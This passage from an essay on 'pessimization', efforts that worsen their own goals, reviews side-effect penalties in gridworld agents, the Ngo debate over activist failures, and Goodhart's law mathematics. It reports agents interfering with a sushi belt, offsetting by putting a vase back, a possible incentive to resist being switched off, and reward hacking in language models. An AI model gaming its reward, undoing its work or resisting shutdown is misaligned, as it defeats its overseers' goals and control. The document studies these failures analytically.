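where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues compared three choices of s′ in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They tested agents in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares, and scored each agent from 0 (the bad behaviour being tested for) to 1 (the best behaviour).

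In one of these worlds, a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent loses reward when the customer eats, because nothing can bring the sushi back. So it takes the dish off the belt, which the researchers call interference. An agent without a penalty scored 0.8, because it usually left the dish alone. An agent with the starting-state baseline and either of the two subtler distance measures scored 0.

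The inaction baseline avoids this by using the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten in that world too, so the agent leaves the sushi alone. But in another gridworld, a vase is heading for the end of the belt, where it will break, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to return to the baseline. This is called offsetting. An agent scored 0.98 here with no penalty and 0 with several versions of the penalty.

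These are small but clear examples of pessimization. The penalty was meant to prevent damage, but it caused damage that the same agent mostly avoided without it. Krakovna and colleagues designed the gridworlds to expose such faults, so the scores don't measure how often they would occur elsewhere.

The third choice, the stepwise inaction baseline, came from Alexander Turner and colleagues. It compares the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action. Each action then incurs its penalty once, and the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. This comparison alone misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is already part of the baseline. So the researchers simulate both worlds forward with the agent inactive and compare the futures. This version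 passed the sushi and vase tests with every measure of distance.

But Krakovna and colleagues found a flaw in it too, which is another case of preemption like the Batman example. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the cup holder, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it itself.

Two years later, several of the same researchers, joined by Ngo, argued against the stepwise baseline in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). They describe an agent that has to go to the shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. When it opens the door, the simulation predicts a broken vase and the agent receives the penalty. Once it is outside, though, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so the broken vase is now the default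 outcome. The agent has already been penalized and gains nothing by closing the door. The researchers recommended going back to a baseline of inaction from the start, when the door was shut. They also stressed that the baseline represents what happens by default, not a safe or sensible course of action, so it can include terrible outcomes that the agent didn't cause.

An organization that reviews itself every year can make the stepwise mistake. Suppose the valley's campaign backs a contract in year one that will bring in dirty fuel in year three. When year three comes, the fuel would arrive whether or not the campaign did anything that year, so the reviewers find nothing wrong. They can see the damage only if they compare the valley with how it would have been without the campaign.

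Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, noted that an agent should be discouraged from putting the vase back on the belt, which undoes the purpose of the task, but encouraged to close the door, which undoes only a means to it. The inaction baseline encourages both actions and the stepwise baseline encourages neither. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues replied that the agent might then ignore damage for the sake of those rewards, that many tasks have no finished state, and that the agent would have a reason to resist being switched off. They added that in a chaotic world, any action eventually changes almost everything, so a strong penalty stops the agent from acting, while a weak one allows real harm.

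Later work hasn't settled which baseline to use. *Low impact agency* (2023) discusses a baseline in which the agent stops acting from now on, and finds that someone still has to decide how far ahead to look. The agent may offset its effects within that window, and the comparison misses any damage that appears later. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, partly because it guarantees that doing nothing incurs no penalty. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) judges that such measures apply only to fairly simple environments like gridworlds, since they require an agent that can observe the state of the world.

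Unlike these designers, people who judge a campaign usually know what it was for, so they can tell which effects matter to its goal. But they can't rerun events to see what would have happened without the campaign, whereas the designers routinely ran the same situation twice.

### When nobody can tell the sign in advance

The filter gamble had a known 20% chance of a lawsuit. If that chance is p, the expected improvement over no effort is 20(1 − p) − 30p, or 20 − 50p, so the expected effect is a reversal when p exceeds 0.4. Suppose the residents can estimate from their evidence only that p is between 0.1 and 0.6. Then the expected effect ranges from 15 points better to 10 points worse.

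Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks much work meant to prevent AI disasters is in this position. His *Quotes* collects recent remarks on how such work could backfire. He doubts that anyone can weigh these effects against the benefits precisely enough to call an intervention good or bad in expectation "without making an arbitrary call". In several of the examples, Holden Karnofsky suggests that research on making AI systems do what people intend might draw effort away from an approach that would have worked, or create a false sense of security, and that a researcher might do good work but annoy one person who turns out to matter enormously.

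Another of the quoted conversations concerns policies that keep powerful AI in few hands, which may make the AI easier to control but also make tyranny easier. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, says that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2. Suppose a policy removes a tenth of that risk and adds one percentage point to the risk of tyranny. If the chance of losing control was 1 in 2, the policy removes five percentage points of risk and is well worth adopting. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, the policy removes only a hundredth of a percentage point and adds a hundred times as much risk of tyranny.

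DiGiovanni describes the common reply that precise numbers only *feel* arbitrary because people are bad at producing them, and that we should still judge actions by our best estimate of their expected value. He cites Soares, who imagines being forced at gunpoint to name a particular minute and says that you had better pick it as well as you can. That is reasonable advice for someone who has to act. But if the residents settle on p = 0.3 because they had to write something down, they have made a decision without learning whether their campaign is likely to make the air worse. DiGiovanni adds that even people who don't mind arbitrary beliefs needn't have precise ones, since they might examine their reaction to the evidence and find that a range describes it most honestly.

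Magnus Vinding instead replies that we would be right to help a stranger in torment without knowing whether this improves the world overall. DiGiovanni finds this appealing, but only where the area considered isn't contrived, we can expect to do good within it, and there are no large, comparably foreseeable effects outside it. He doubts that campaigning for veganism meets these conditions, because less demand for meat means less farmland, which could mean more wild animals and so more suffering in the wild. A commenter found this reasoning much less certain than the claim that factory farms cause enormous suffering. DiGiovanni answered that he had meant small changes in demand, whose effect on land use he thinks is fairly well supported.

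For pessimization, a restricted area is often enough, because the question is only whether an effort worsened its own goal. The residents can learn a lot about filters and lawsuits without settling how clean air affects the far future. But restricting the area doesn't always reduce the uncertainty. False security about AI would damage the goal of the people working on AI safety, so the uncertainty remains even when we consider only that goal. In such cases "we can't tell whether this is an expected reversal" is a legitimate verdict, and a critic who claims that it is one needs to defend a range for p as much as the campaigners do.

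### Stating the baseline first

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing the risks of an AI agent's actions by comparing each action with a safe default. The contract fixes the default for every situation, so the operator can't choose a different one after seeing the price. Likewise, anyone who plans to judge a campaign should write down, before looking at the result, how and when to measure the goal, which baseline to use, and whether to judge the actual effect or the expected one. For a charge of pessimization, the baseline should normally be what would most likely have happened without the campaign, including anything other people would then have done. If the results are already in, the judge can still give the verdict under every plausible baseline instead of picking one.

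In the valley, a fair judge might decide beforehand to use the actual index after five years and to assume a three-in-four chance that the experienced group would go ahead. The expected index without the residents' campaign is then 115. The index ended at 120, so by that baseline their campaign made the air five points worse.

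## Ordinary failure, mistakes and bad luck

The valley's campaign may have left the air five points worse because of one bad decision or bad luck. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply to Ngo, argues that most failed movements have explanations of this kind. It agrees that movements sometimes end with more of what they opposed, but says it is more useful to look for the particular causes than to give all the results a common name.

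Activists gather where the problems are, so onlookers may blame them for a decline they had no part in. River campaigners, for example, gather in towns with filthy rivers.

The problems are also hard. Activists often try to change structural conditions that many people benefit from. Sometimes those people win, and the activists' loss is an ordinary failure rather than pessimization.

Activists also make mistakes, and in some fields one big mistake can outweigh a lot of good work. Suppose a campaign wins nine changes that each lower a pollution index by one point, then backs a fuel that raises it by 15. The index ends up six points higher, even though nine of the campaign's ten choices were right.

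Popular causes also attract opportunists. In the critic's example, people who have never thought about the environment become environmentalists when someone wants to build near them.

Finally, the critic accuses Ngo of comparing real groups with an imaginary group that never makes mistakes. Real groups face choices in which every option has drawbacks. Suppose campaigners want to stop an oil refinery on a wetland. They could recruit people worried about carbon emissions, people who care about biodiversity, countryside lovers, neighbours who dislike noise, and people who oppose big companies whatever they do. They don't know whether they need two of these groups or all five.

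Later, a green-energy company wants to put solar panels on farmland, and the countryside lovers object. The campaigners now have to fight people they recruited. But if farmers want to convert a moor, the campaigners may need those same people to stop them. Someone who saw only the fight over the solar panels might call the alliance self-sabotage, even though breaking it up could have meant losing the moor. The campaigners could also disband, but whoever replaces them could do better or worse. The critic concludes that a bad record is not strong evidence that a group did worse than its replacement would have.

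Not all of these explanations count against pessimization. The working definition excludes activists who changed nothing. But if a group's own mistake did more harm than all its good work put right, the case meets all four conditions. Opportunists using a movement's popularity to bring about what it opposed is close to what Ngo calls indirect pessimization. So the critic has not shown that reversals don't happen. The disagreement is about whether some kinds of effort *tend* to reverse, and whether the cases have enough in common to deserve a name.

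### Three disputed cases

Ngo listed examples in a separate thread on what he calls "the activist's curse". The critic found two of them baffling because neither seems to involve a reversal. Liberalism spread over half the world and dominated it for at least half a century, so it is odd to say that it achieved the opposite of its goal just because people later moved away from it. Transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings with technology, hasn't made anyone less enhanced. The critic then discusses three cases that are harder to dismiss.

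The Bolsheviks wanted to end the power of a small aristocratic class, and they created an even smaller and more tyrannical one. According to the critic, Russia had a strong tendency to fall back into that kind of rule, the Bolsheviks misunderstood how economics and power work, and Stalin exploited a popular ideology to become a dictator. Someone who sees pessimization here could answer that the party's method caused the harm, because concentrating power to defeat the old rulers also created the means of control that a new tyrant needed, just as building an asteroid defence would also create a weapon.

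The critic credits the Bolsheviks with getting rid of the Tsar, but the Tsar abdicated in March 1917, months before they seized power from the Provisional Government. The baseline should therefore be whatever would have become of that government without them, which might have been a democracy or another dictatorship. The critic thinks the Bolsheviks were probably worse than the average replacement revolution, but not the worst possible one, because the state they founded eventually produced Gorbachev and a period of hope. This judgment nearly concedes the case, since the average replacement revolution is the critic's own baseline.

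It still doesn't show that revolutions of this kind tend to go wrong. To show that, historians would have to compare revolutions in countries with similar histories and enemies. If such countries slide back into tyranny no matter who takes over, revolutionaries who divided power among rival bodies should have ended up under a dictator about as often as those who gave it all to one party.

On environmentalists and nuclear power, Ngo suspects a fear of success, while the critic sees honest mistakes that planning laws magnified. The critic also doubts that environmentalists deserve all the blame for the state of nuclear power. Britain also struggles to build reservoirs and housing, even where the obstacles, such as rules about having windows on two sides of every flat, have nothing to do with environmentalism.

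One could compare large projects under the same planning laws, some of which environmentalists fought and some of which they left alone. If the nuclear plants took no longer and failed no more often than the others, the campaigners probably made little difference. If the plants did much worse, that still wouldn't show what the campaigners' motives were. Their private letters and minutes might help, and so might the behaviour of those who came to believe that reactors were safe. People who had made an honest mistake should mostly have dropped their opposition, while people who feared losing their cause would have looked for a new objection.

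Even then, the movement affected more than nuclear power. Anyone judging environmentalism as a whole would have to count any rivers and forests it saved, and the critic is unsure whether organized environmentalism did better or worse than whatever would have taken its place.

The third case is the AI safety movement. Its early advocates warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, yet several companies now racing to build it came out of their community. Ngo thinks this happened because the advocates drew attention to how powerful AI might become without offering many useful things to do about it, so much of that attention went into founding companies. The critic agrees that many people heard that AI was huge and missed the warning that it was a huge threat, but adds that some founders didn't listen and others used talk of safety to get money from grantmakers. The critic thinks the advocates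 did much better than the people who would otherwise have led the field, who would have been optimistic futurists who hardly noticed the danger.

To decide this, it would help to know how much sooner the companies appeared because of the warnings, and how much the warnings reduced the danger, for instance by leading people to work on safety who would otherwise have done something else. Founders' and investors' correspondence from the time might reveal the first. The second is much harder to establish, because nobody knows the outcome yet. The advocates probably helped if they brought the race forward by six months and created a whole field of research, but Ngo is probably right if they brought it forward by ten years and the research achieved little.

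### What Ngo accepted

In the comments on *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, Ngo compared his concept with "Moloch", Scott Alexander's name for whatever makes people fail to coordinate even when they would all gain by it. He suspected that the critic could have written nearly the same essay about Moloch. When a fishery collapses because each captain took a few more fish before the others could, each captain's decision has an ordinary explanation. But someone who sees only greedy captains may not think of a quota, which is the obvious remedy once they see the collapse as a failure to coordinate.

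Ngo acknowledged that the comparison partly supports his critic. He had criticized the idea of Moloch for judging real failures against an imaginary world with perfect coordination, which is very close to the critic's complaint about him. He had made a similar objection to Yudkowsky's "civilizational inadequacy", a name for society's failure to do things it could and should do. He concluded that people shouldn't decide what to do directly from any of the three ideas.

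The critic also worried that if the word caught on, people who had done nothing could tell those who tried and failed that they had only made things worse. Groups might stop investigating why they failed, because "pessimization" would sound like an explanation. Well-read people would be the most likely to be scared off from acting, even though they might have done better than whoever acted in their place. The critic compared the word to "luxury belief", an accusation that rich people can expect when they disagree with someone poor. Ngo agreed that the concept was dangerous and that people could use it to demoralize others.

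Ngo had claimed that Western elites generally support Hamas, and when people objected, he said that this fitted his model of pessimization. The critic thought the claim was very wrong and that the concept was serving as a mental shortcut. Ngo replied that he should have phrased it more carefully, because "support" can mean anything from fighting for a group to failing to condemn it, but he still thought his core point was correct. Whoever is right about the politics, a charge of pessimization is very hard to refute if the person making it can choose afterwards which meaning of "support" applies.

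By the end, their views had moved closer. The critic suggested Ngo might mean that activists often work in adversarial domains, where someone stands to gain from their errors, and that a small error there harms the cause much more than it would elsewhere. This might happen often enough to need a name, even if the cases look quite different, because a name would let people search for remedies that work in most of them.

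Ngo called this closer to his view, but he didn't think activism was special. He expects that law firms often pessimize their stated respect for the law, and that this surprises people less because they take activists more at face value than they do law firms. He added that every domain is adversarial for someone with a lot of internal conflict, since parts of the person are working against each other.

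### Virtue as a remedy

Ngo's remedy is virtue ethics, which starts from traits of character, such as courage and integrity, rather than from rules or consequences. He would like people to say "be virtuous" and almost never "stop pessimizing". He draws on Malcolm Ocean's observation that wanting to get away from something is a poor guide to action. A committee whose principle is "don't pessimize" can follow it perfectly by doing nothing, and if it does act, its members will probably spend their time accusing each other.

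Suppose that in July one member of the library committee notices that the children have begun to hate the log sheets. Everyone else is pleased with the totals, and whoever objects will be unpopular. Someone with courage objects anyway, and someone with integrity doesn't adjust the figures before the meeting. The committee can then drop the prizes while most of the children still like reading.

The critic compared three moral theories with three ways of storing passwords. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, is like keeping the passwords in plain text. Deontology, which relies on rules, is like encrypting them on a secure part of the disk. Virtue ethics is like salting and hashing them. The computer adds random characters to each password and stores only the result of a calculation that is very hard to reverse, so a thief who steals the file still doesn't have the passwords.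 The critic admitted that the analogy didn't quite fit.

Ngo liked it better than the critic did. He thinks that rules and virtues are both robust against adversaries, unlike calculating consequences, and that virtues, unlike rules, also scale. Presumably rules don't scale because someone has to write one for each kind of situation, while an honest person can be honest in a situation nobody foresaw.

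The critic predicted that if virtue ethics, or something like it, solves most of these problems, then the problems shared something that deserves a label. This is weak support for the concept, because one remedy can help with many unrelated problems, as sleeping well improves both driving and chess. Honest, brave committees probably do better at almost everything, including the many tasks that would never have produced the opposite of their goal.

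A sharper prediction would be that virtue prevents reversals more than it prevents other disappointments. Suppose that, of 100 ordinary committees, 40 achieve less than they hoped and another 20 make things worse. If the figures for 100 virtuous committees are 20 and 10, virtue has halved both kinds of failure, and the results don't show that it particularly prevents reversals. If they are 40 and 5, Ngo has a much better case. Someone would have to rate the committees' virtue before seeing their results, because raters might otherwise call people brave for turning out to be right. Neither Ngo nor the critic offered this kind of evidence.

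### Reversals that happen by chance

One commenter on the exchange described revolution as a gamble. The existing order is hard to change, so people who think it is bad enough destabilize it and try to shape what replaces it. They may discover only after the old order has fallen that their allies have conflicting aims, and they can lose so badly that they end up worse off than before.

The critic answered that gradual reform has the same problem. In the critic's analogy, the world is a boulder at the bottom of a basin, and reformers slowly roll it up towards a mountain pass. Halfway up, a few of their helpers notice an easier path and push the boulder down into a different crater. Both analogies show how an effort can end in a reversal, without implying that most do.

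Another commenter made the point in terms of reasoning, where some errors lead specifically away from the truth and others only scatter beliefs at random. The commenter thought that the first kind are rarely predictably stronger than the pressure towards truth, so movements that backfired had usually just been unlucky and made one or two big mistakes.

Noise alone can produce many apparent reversals. Suppose 100 towns run reading schemes that have no effect, so children read for an average of three hours a week with or without them. Individual towns still vary because of the weather, school timetables and new games. Suppose the results follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of half an hour, so about two-thirds of the towns land within half an hour of the average.

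About 50 of the 100 towns will then finish below three hours. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values fall more than two standard deviations below the average, so on average two or three towns will finish below two hours, as the library with the prizes did. In each of these towns, someone could argue convincingly that the prizes made children see reading as a chore, even though the prizes had no effect. The chance that at least one of the 100 towns finishes below two hours is about 90%.

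A long list of disasters also doesn't show that schemes are harmful on average. Suppose every scheme really adds 15 minutes a week, and 10,000 towns run one. About 62 of them will still finish below two hours. A writer who collects only striking cases could fill a book with accurate accounts of those 62 towns.

The same objection applies to Ngo's examples, because he chose them for being striking. It also applies to the three cases in *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, because the critic took them from Ngo's side of the argument. All these examples can show that a reversal is possible and suggest how it might happen, but they can't show how often it happens.

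But the summary that the critic and Ngo nearly agreed on describes something other than noise. Suppose instead that the differences between towns come from the librarians' own choices. Good and bad choices are equally common and would have equally large effects, but circumstances double the damage from every bad one. The table gives the expected results for 100 towns in each situation.

| Situation | Below 3 hours | Below 2 hours | Above 4 hours | Average hours |
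|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemes do nothing | 50 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.00 |
| Every scheme adds 15 minutes | 31 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 3.25 |
| Bad choices do double damage | 50 | 16 | 2.3 | 2.80 |

When bad choices do double damage, half the towns still finish above the baseline, but the schemes make things worse on average and serious reversals are about seven times as common as they would be by chance. An ordinary mistake by a librarian explains each of those reversals. So the critic can be right about each case while Ngo is right about the tendency. They would have to settle whether errors do more harm than equally large good decisions do good, and in which fields.

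### Tests for a tendency

A test of whether efforts of some kind tend to reverse should start with a complete list of them, or a random sample, drawn up before looking at the results. The simplest test is to count how many ended below the baseline. If each of 20 schemes is equally likely to end above or below it, the chance that 15 or more end below is about 2%. Fifteen reversals out of 20 would therefore be fairly good evidence of a tendency, but 15 collected from newspapers would be very weak evidence.

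The count can mislead if all 20 towns had the same heatwave, because they are then closer to one case than to 20. It can also miss a real tendency, as it would in the towns where bad choices do double damage, because only half of them end below three hours. One therefore has to look at the average and the size of the losses as well as their number.

Repeated results in the same direction don't show what caused them, so it helps if someone names a mechanism in advance. Suppose a psychologist predicts that prizes will make reading feel like paid work. Reading should fall most among the children who enjoyed it most before the scheme, and they should still be reading less after the prizes stop. Towns that use log sheets without prizes should be unaffected. If reading fell only because of a hot summer, there is no reason to expect that pattern.

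A mechanism that someone picks after a failure is worth much less as an explanation. Ngo's thread on the activist's curse discusses twelve points, and the critic recommends them to anyone planning a campaign. A long list is helpful for planning, but it makes failures too easy to explain. If each of twelve mechanisms has a 10% chance of seeming to fit an unrelated failure, and these chances are independent, at least one will seem to fit 72% of the time. Ngo was therefore right to say that it would count against his concept if he couldn't formalize its mechanisms. Until he does, it is hard to say which results would prove him wrong.

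Another test is whether more effort does more harm. If the prizes themselves put children off, bigger prizes should usually do more harm, at least over some range. Towns that spend £1,000, £2,000 and £4,000 might see reading fall by 6, 12 and 24 minutes a week. Bad luck wouldn't produce such a steady decline, but it might make the results of the largest schemes more variable, so that both the best and the worst come from the towns that spend most. The test should therefore compare average results at each level of spending, rather than the most memorable disasters.

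The critic's first point, that activists gather where the problems are, applies to this test too. Towns where reading is already collapsing may spend the most on prizes. Spending and decline would then rise together even if the prizes helped a little. The towns could avoid this problem by drawing lots for the size of their prize budgets, so that the worst-off towns are no more likely than the others to get the largest. Historians can't assign revolutions by lot, so they would have to compare movements that faced similar conditions but put in different amounts of effort.

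## Goodhart's law and when optimizing a proxy reverses the goal

Goodhart's law is probably the best known of the mechanisms that someone could name before an effort goes wrong. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Most people know the version that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits the rewording to Keith Hoskin, a year before Strathern.

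Both sentences are about the measure, whereas pessimization depends only on what happens to the goal, G. If the library's log sheets become useless as a measure of reading, the children may still be reading as much as before.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its link with the goal:

- Regressional: people who pick the options with the highest proxy also pick the ones with lucky errors, like a basketball coach who drafts players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019).
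- Extremal: at extreme values the proxy and the goal may no longer be related in the usual way, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for.
- Causal: the attempt to raise the proxy changes what connects it to the goal, as when a teacher drills pupils in exam technique and their marks then reveal less about what they know.
- Adversarial: somebody else, with different aims, exploits the choice of proxy.

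### Selecting with a flawed measure

Suppose the library has tried 30 reading schemes. Ten raised reading by an hour a week, ten did nothing and ten lowered it by an hour. The log sheets are accurate, except that a clerk mistakenly added ten hours to one scheme's total in each group of ten. The librarians see only M, the change on the log sheets, and keep the schemes for which M is at least some threshold m.

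With the bar at 1, they keep 12 schemes: all ten good ones, one that did nothing and one that did harm. The average gain is 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75 hours. With the bar at 5, they keep only the three schemes with slips, and the average gain is zero. By being too strict, they lost the benefit of selecting, but they did no worse than if they had chosen at random.

That holds much more generally. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat optimization in the same way as this example. M = G + ξ, one keeps only the options with M ≥ m, and a higher m stands for harder optimization. Suppose ξ is independent of G, so that knowing how good an option is tells you nothing about its error. An option with goal value g then clears the bar with probability

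h(g) = P(M ≥ m | G = g) = P(ξ ≥ m − g)

As g rises, m − g falls, so the option needs less help from the error. Its chance of clearing the bar may rise or stay the same, but it never falls. To get the average of G among the options that clear the bar, weight each option by its chance of doing so:

E[G | M ≥ m] = E[G·h(G)] ÷ E[h(G)] = E[G] + Cov(G, h(G)) ÷ E[h(G)]

The covariance can't be negative. Draw two options at random, with goal values G₁ and G₂, and multiply G₁ − G₂ by h(G₁) − h(G₂). The better option has at least as good a chance of clearing the bar, so the two differences never have opposite signs and the product is never below zero. The average of that product is twice the covariance. So

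E[G | M ≥ m] ≥ E[G]

Independent error can waste effort and lose gains made under weaker selection, but it can't push the average value of G below that of a random draw. This holds however large the errors are and whether or not they average zero, provided only that G has an average and some options meet the selection threshold.

The result holds only on average. One of the three schemes that pass the threshold of 5 lowers reading, and the librarians may adopt that one. The comparison is also with a random choice among the available schemes, which may be worse than adopting none. If 25 of the 30 schemes had been harmful, a library with a very noisy measure would probably have been wise to run none of them.

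### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang examine how the correlation between G and M among the options that clear the bar changes as the bar rises. If the correlation goes to about zero, further optimization is useless, and they call this a weak Goodhart's law. If it becomes negative, further optimization lowers the goal, and they call this a strong Goodhart's law.

Which of these happens depends largely on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. An option with a low G needs a larger error to clear a high bar on M than an option with a high G does. If errors follow a normal distribution, the expected excess over the required error shrinks as the required error grows, so among the options that clear the bar, the better ones still tend to have higher scores. If errors follow an exponential distribution, the expected excess is always the same,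 and M no longer separates the good options from the bad ones. If errors follow a power law, where enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so, the expected excess grows, and the worse options tend to have higher scores.

The distributions of the goal and the error can make a large difference. Suppose the errors vary a tenth as much as the goal, so that G and M have a correlation of about 0.995 across all the options. If both the goal and the error are normal, M remains a useful guide until one is picking roughly the best of 5 × 10²¹ options. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that keeping fewer than the top 10% of options can already be counterproductive. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

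In that power-law case, the average of G first rises, then drops sharply, and finally settles at 0.5, the average of a random draw. This is as far as the derivation allows it to fall. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the error a log-normal distribution, their simulations suggested that the goal rises, falls, and then rises again to a new high, although they warn that the numerical results may be unreliable. Something similar happens in the library example, where setting the bar at 11 leaves only one scheme, a good one that also had a slip.

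*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for language models trained with a penalty for drifting away from the original model, like the penalty OpenAI used in 2019. If the reward has heavy-tailed errors, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward while being of "no more utility than the base model". If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best models become arbitrarily useful. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, but warn that future ones may not. Training that leaves a model only as useful as it was before is wasted, but it doesn't reverse the goal.

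Majka and El-Mhamdi revised the labels to depend more on what happens to the goal. There is no Goodhart effect if the measure M stays informative and the goal goes to its maximum. In the new "benign" case, M stops being informative but the goal still goes to its maximum. The effect is weak if the average goal stays below its maximum, and strong if it goes to its minimum.

So "strong" now has two meanings. In the 2024 work it means that the goal falls as the proxy rises. In the 2025 table of definitions it means that the goal tends to the lowest value it can take, although the accompanying text still describes the strong case as one where the goal decreases. These are the labels for three cases with independent errors:

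| Goal and error | Average G as the bar rises | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Goal even from 0 to 1, exponential error | Rises, then levels off | Weak | Weak |
| Goal even from 0 to 1, power-law error | Rises, then falls back to 0.5 | Strong | Weak |

Readers who see the term "strong Goodhart's law" therefore need to check which definition the writer is using. In the bottom row, optimizing too hard loses everything that moderate optimization gained, but the average never drops below what a random draw would give.

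### When the error depends on the goal

Now suppose that all three errors in the library's records happened in schemes that lowered reading, instead of being spread evenly. Perhaps those schemes paid the most, which put children off books and also gave them a reason to pad their log sheets. There are still three errors of ten hours in 30 trials. With the bar at 1, the librarians keep the ten good schemes and three bad ones, for an average gain of about 0.54 hours. With the bar at 5, they keep only the three bad ones, and reading falls by an hour, which is worse than if they had chosen schemes at random.

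Majka and El-Mhamdi give a mathematical example of the same thing. G is never negative, has an average of 1 and follows an exponential distribution, so low values are common. Worse options tend to have larger errors. Two settings, η and b, fix the smallest possible error and how quickly large errors become rare. With η = 1 and b = 3, an option with goal value g has an error above x with probability

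P(ξ > x | G = g) = e^(−g(x² − 1)), for x above 1

Before any selection, the density of G is e^(−g). Multiplying the two gives e^(−x²g), which has the shape of an exponential distribution with an average of 1/x². Selecting for errors above 10 therefore leaves G with an average of 0.01, a hundredth of its average without selection.

In practice people select on M, since they can't see the error. Working out the averages numerically for the same example gives a more gradual picture:

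| Options kept | Average G |
|---|---|
| All | 1.00 |
| M > 4 | 1.82 |
| M > 6 | 1.25 |
| M > 10 | 0.14 |
| M > 20 | 0.0025 |

The average at M > 10 is higher than 0.01 because a few excellent options score above 10 on merit. Hardly any score above 20 that way. Someone who checked the results at a threshold of 4 would have found that selecting by the measure had nearly doubled the average value of the goal, and might reasonably have decided to raise the threshold.

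Thinner tails don't prevent this. Raising b from 3 to 5 makes large errors rarer, but selecting for errors above 10 then leaves an average G of 0.0001. An option that produces a large error despite the thinner tail is even more likely to be terrible.

Dependence doesn't always cause a reversal, though. If G and ξ are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that for a high bar the average goal is about

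m(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

The denominator is the variance of M, which is positive, so the goal falls only if a + c, the covariance between G and M across all the options, is negative. In that case, optimizing the proxy would lower the goal from the start. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this out by assuming that the goal varies more than the error does. With normal distributions, therefore, a proxy that helps at first keeps helping, and a later reversal requires some other relationship between the goal and the error.

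The usual checks on a measure, for bias and for differences in the typical size of its errors, may not detect such a relationship. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and varies equally at every value of G. The only difference is that worse options more often have extremely large errors. As the bar rises, the average value of G among the options that clear it falls without limit.

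How often errors depend on the goal in this way is an empirical question, but there are reasons to expect it. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), hard optimization pushes an AI model towards outputs that were rare in its evaluator's training data. On such outputs, the evaluator tends to reward superficial signs of quality. The errors then depend on which outputs the optimizer has found, and it selects for high scores. The survey defines reward hacking as a shift towards outputs that raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

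Another reason is that a system can change the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose between versions of the program underestimated that drift. Across 100,000 versions, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The highest score on the goal was 56,539, but the version with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal. Whether that is a reversal depends on what a typical version would have scored. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real recommendation systems.

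### A shared budget

A proxy can also reverse a goal even when it is measured correctly, because it leaves something out. Suppose the library has ten staff hours a week and spends a hours getting children to read more pages and b hours helping them find books they love. The value is √a + √b, so each extra hour on either task adds less than the one before. The best split is five hours each, which gives a value of 4.47.

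Now the council rewards the library for pages alone. The staff move hours from finding books (b) to pages (a) until a is ten and b is zero, and the value drops to 3.16, even though every page they report is real. The value ends lower than it began from any starting point with some hours in both tasks. If the library had started with two hours on pages and eight on finding books, the value would have risen from 4.24 to 4.47 as the hours evened out, and then dropped to 3.16. That is also lower than 4.22, the average value from choosing the split at random.

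The independence result doesn't apply here because the error depends on how the budget is split. If the proxy is √a, the error is ξ = −√b. Once the library spends more than half its hours on pages, each further hour there raises the proxy but lowers the omitted part, √b, by more, so the total value falls.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, people care about several features of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and a robot's instructions mention only some of them. If the robot's optimization converges, every feature the instructions leave out ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature they do mention.

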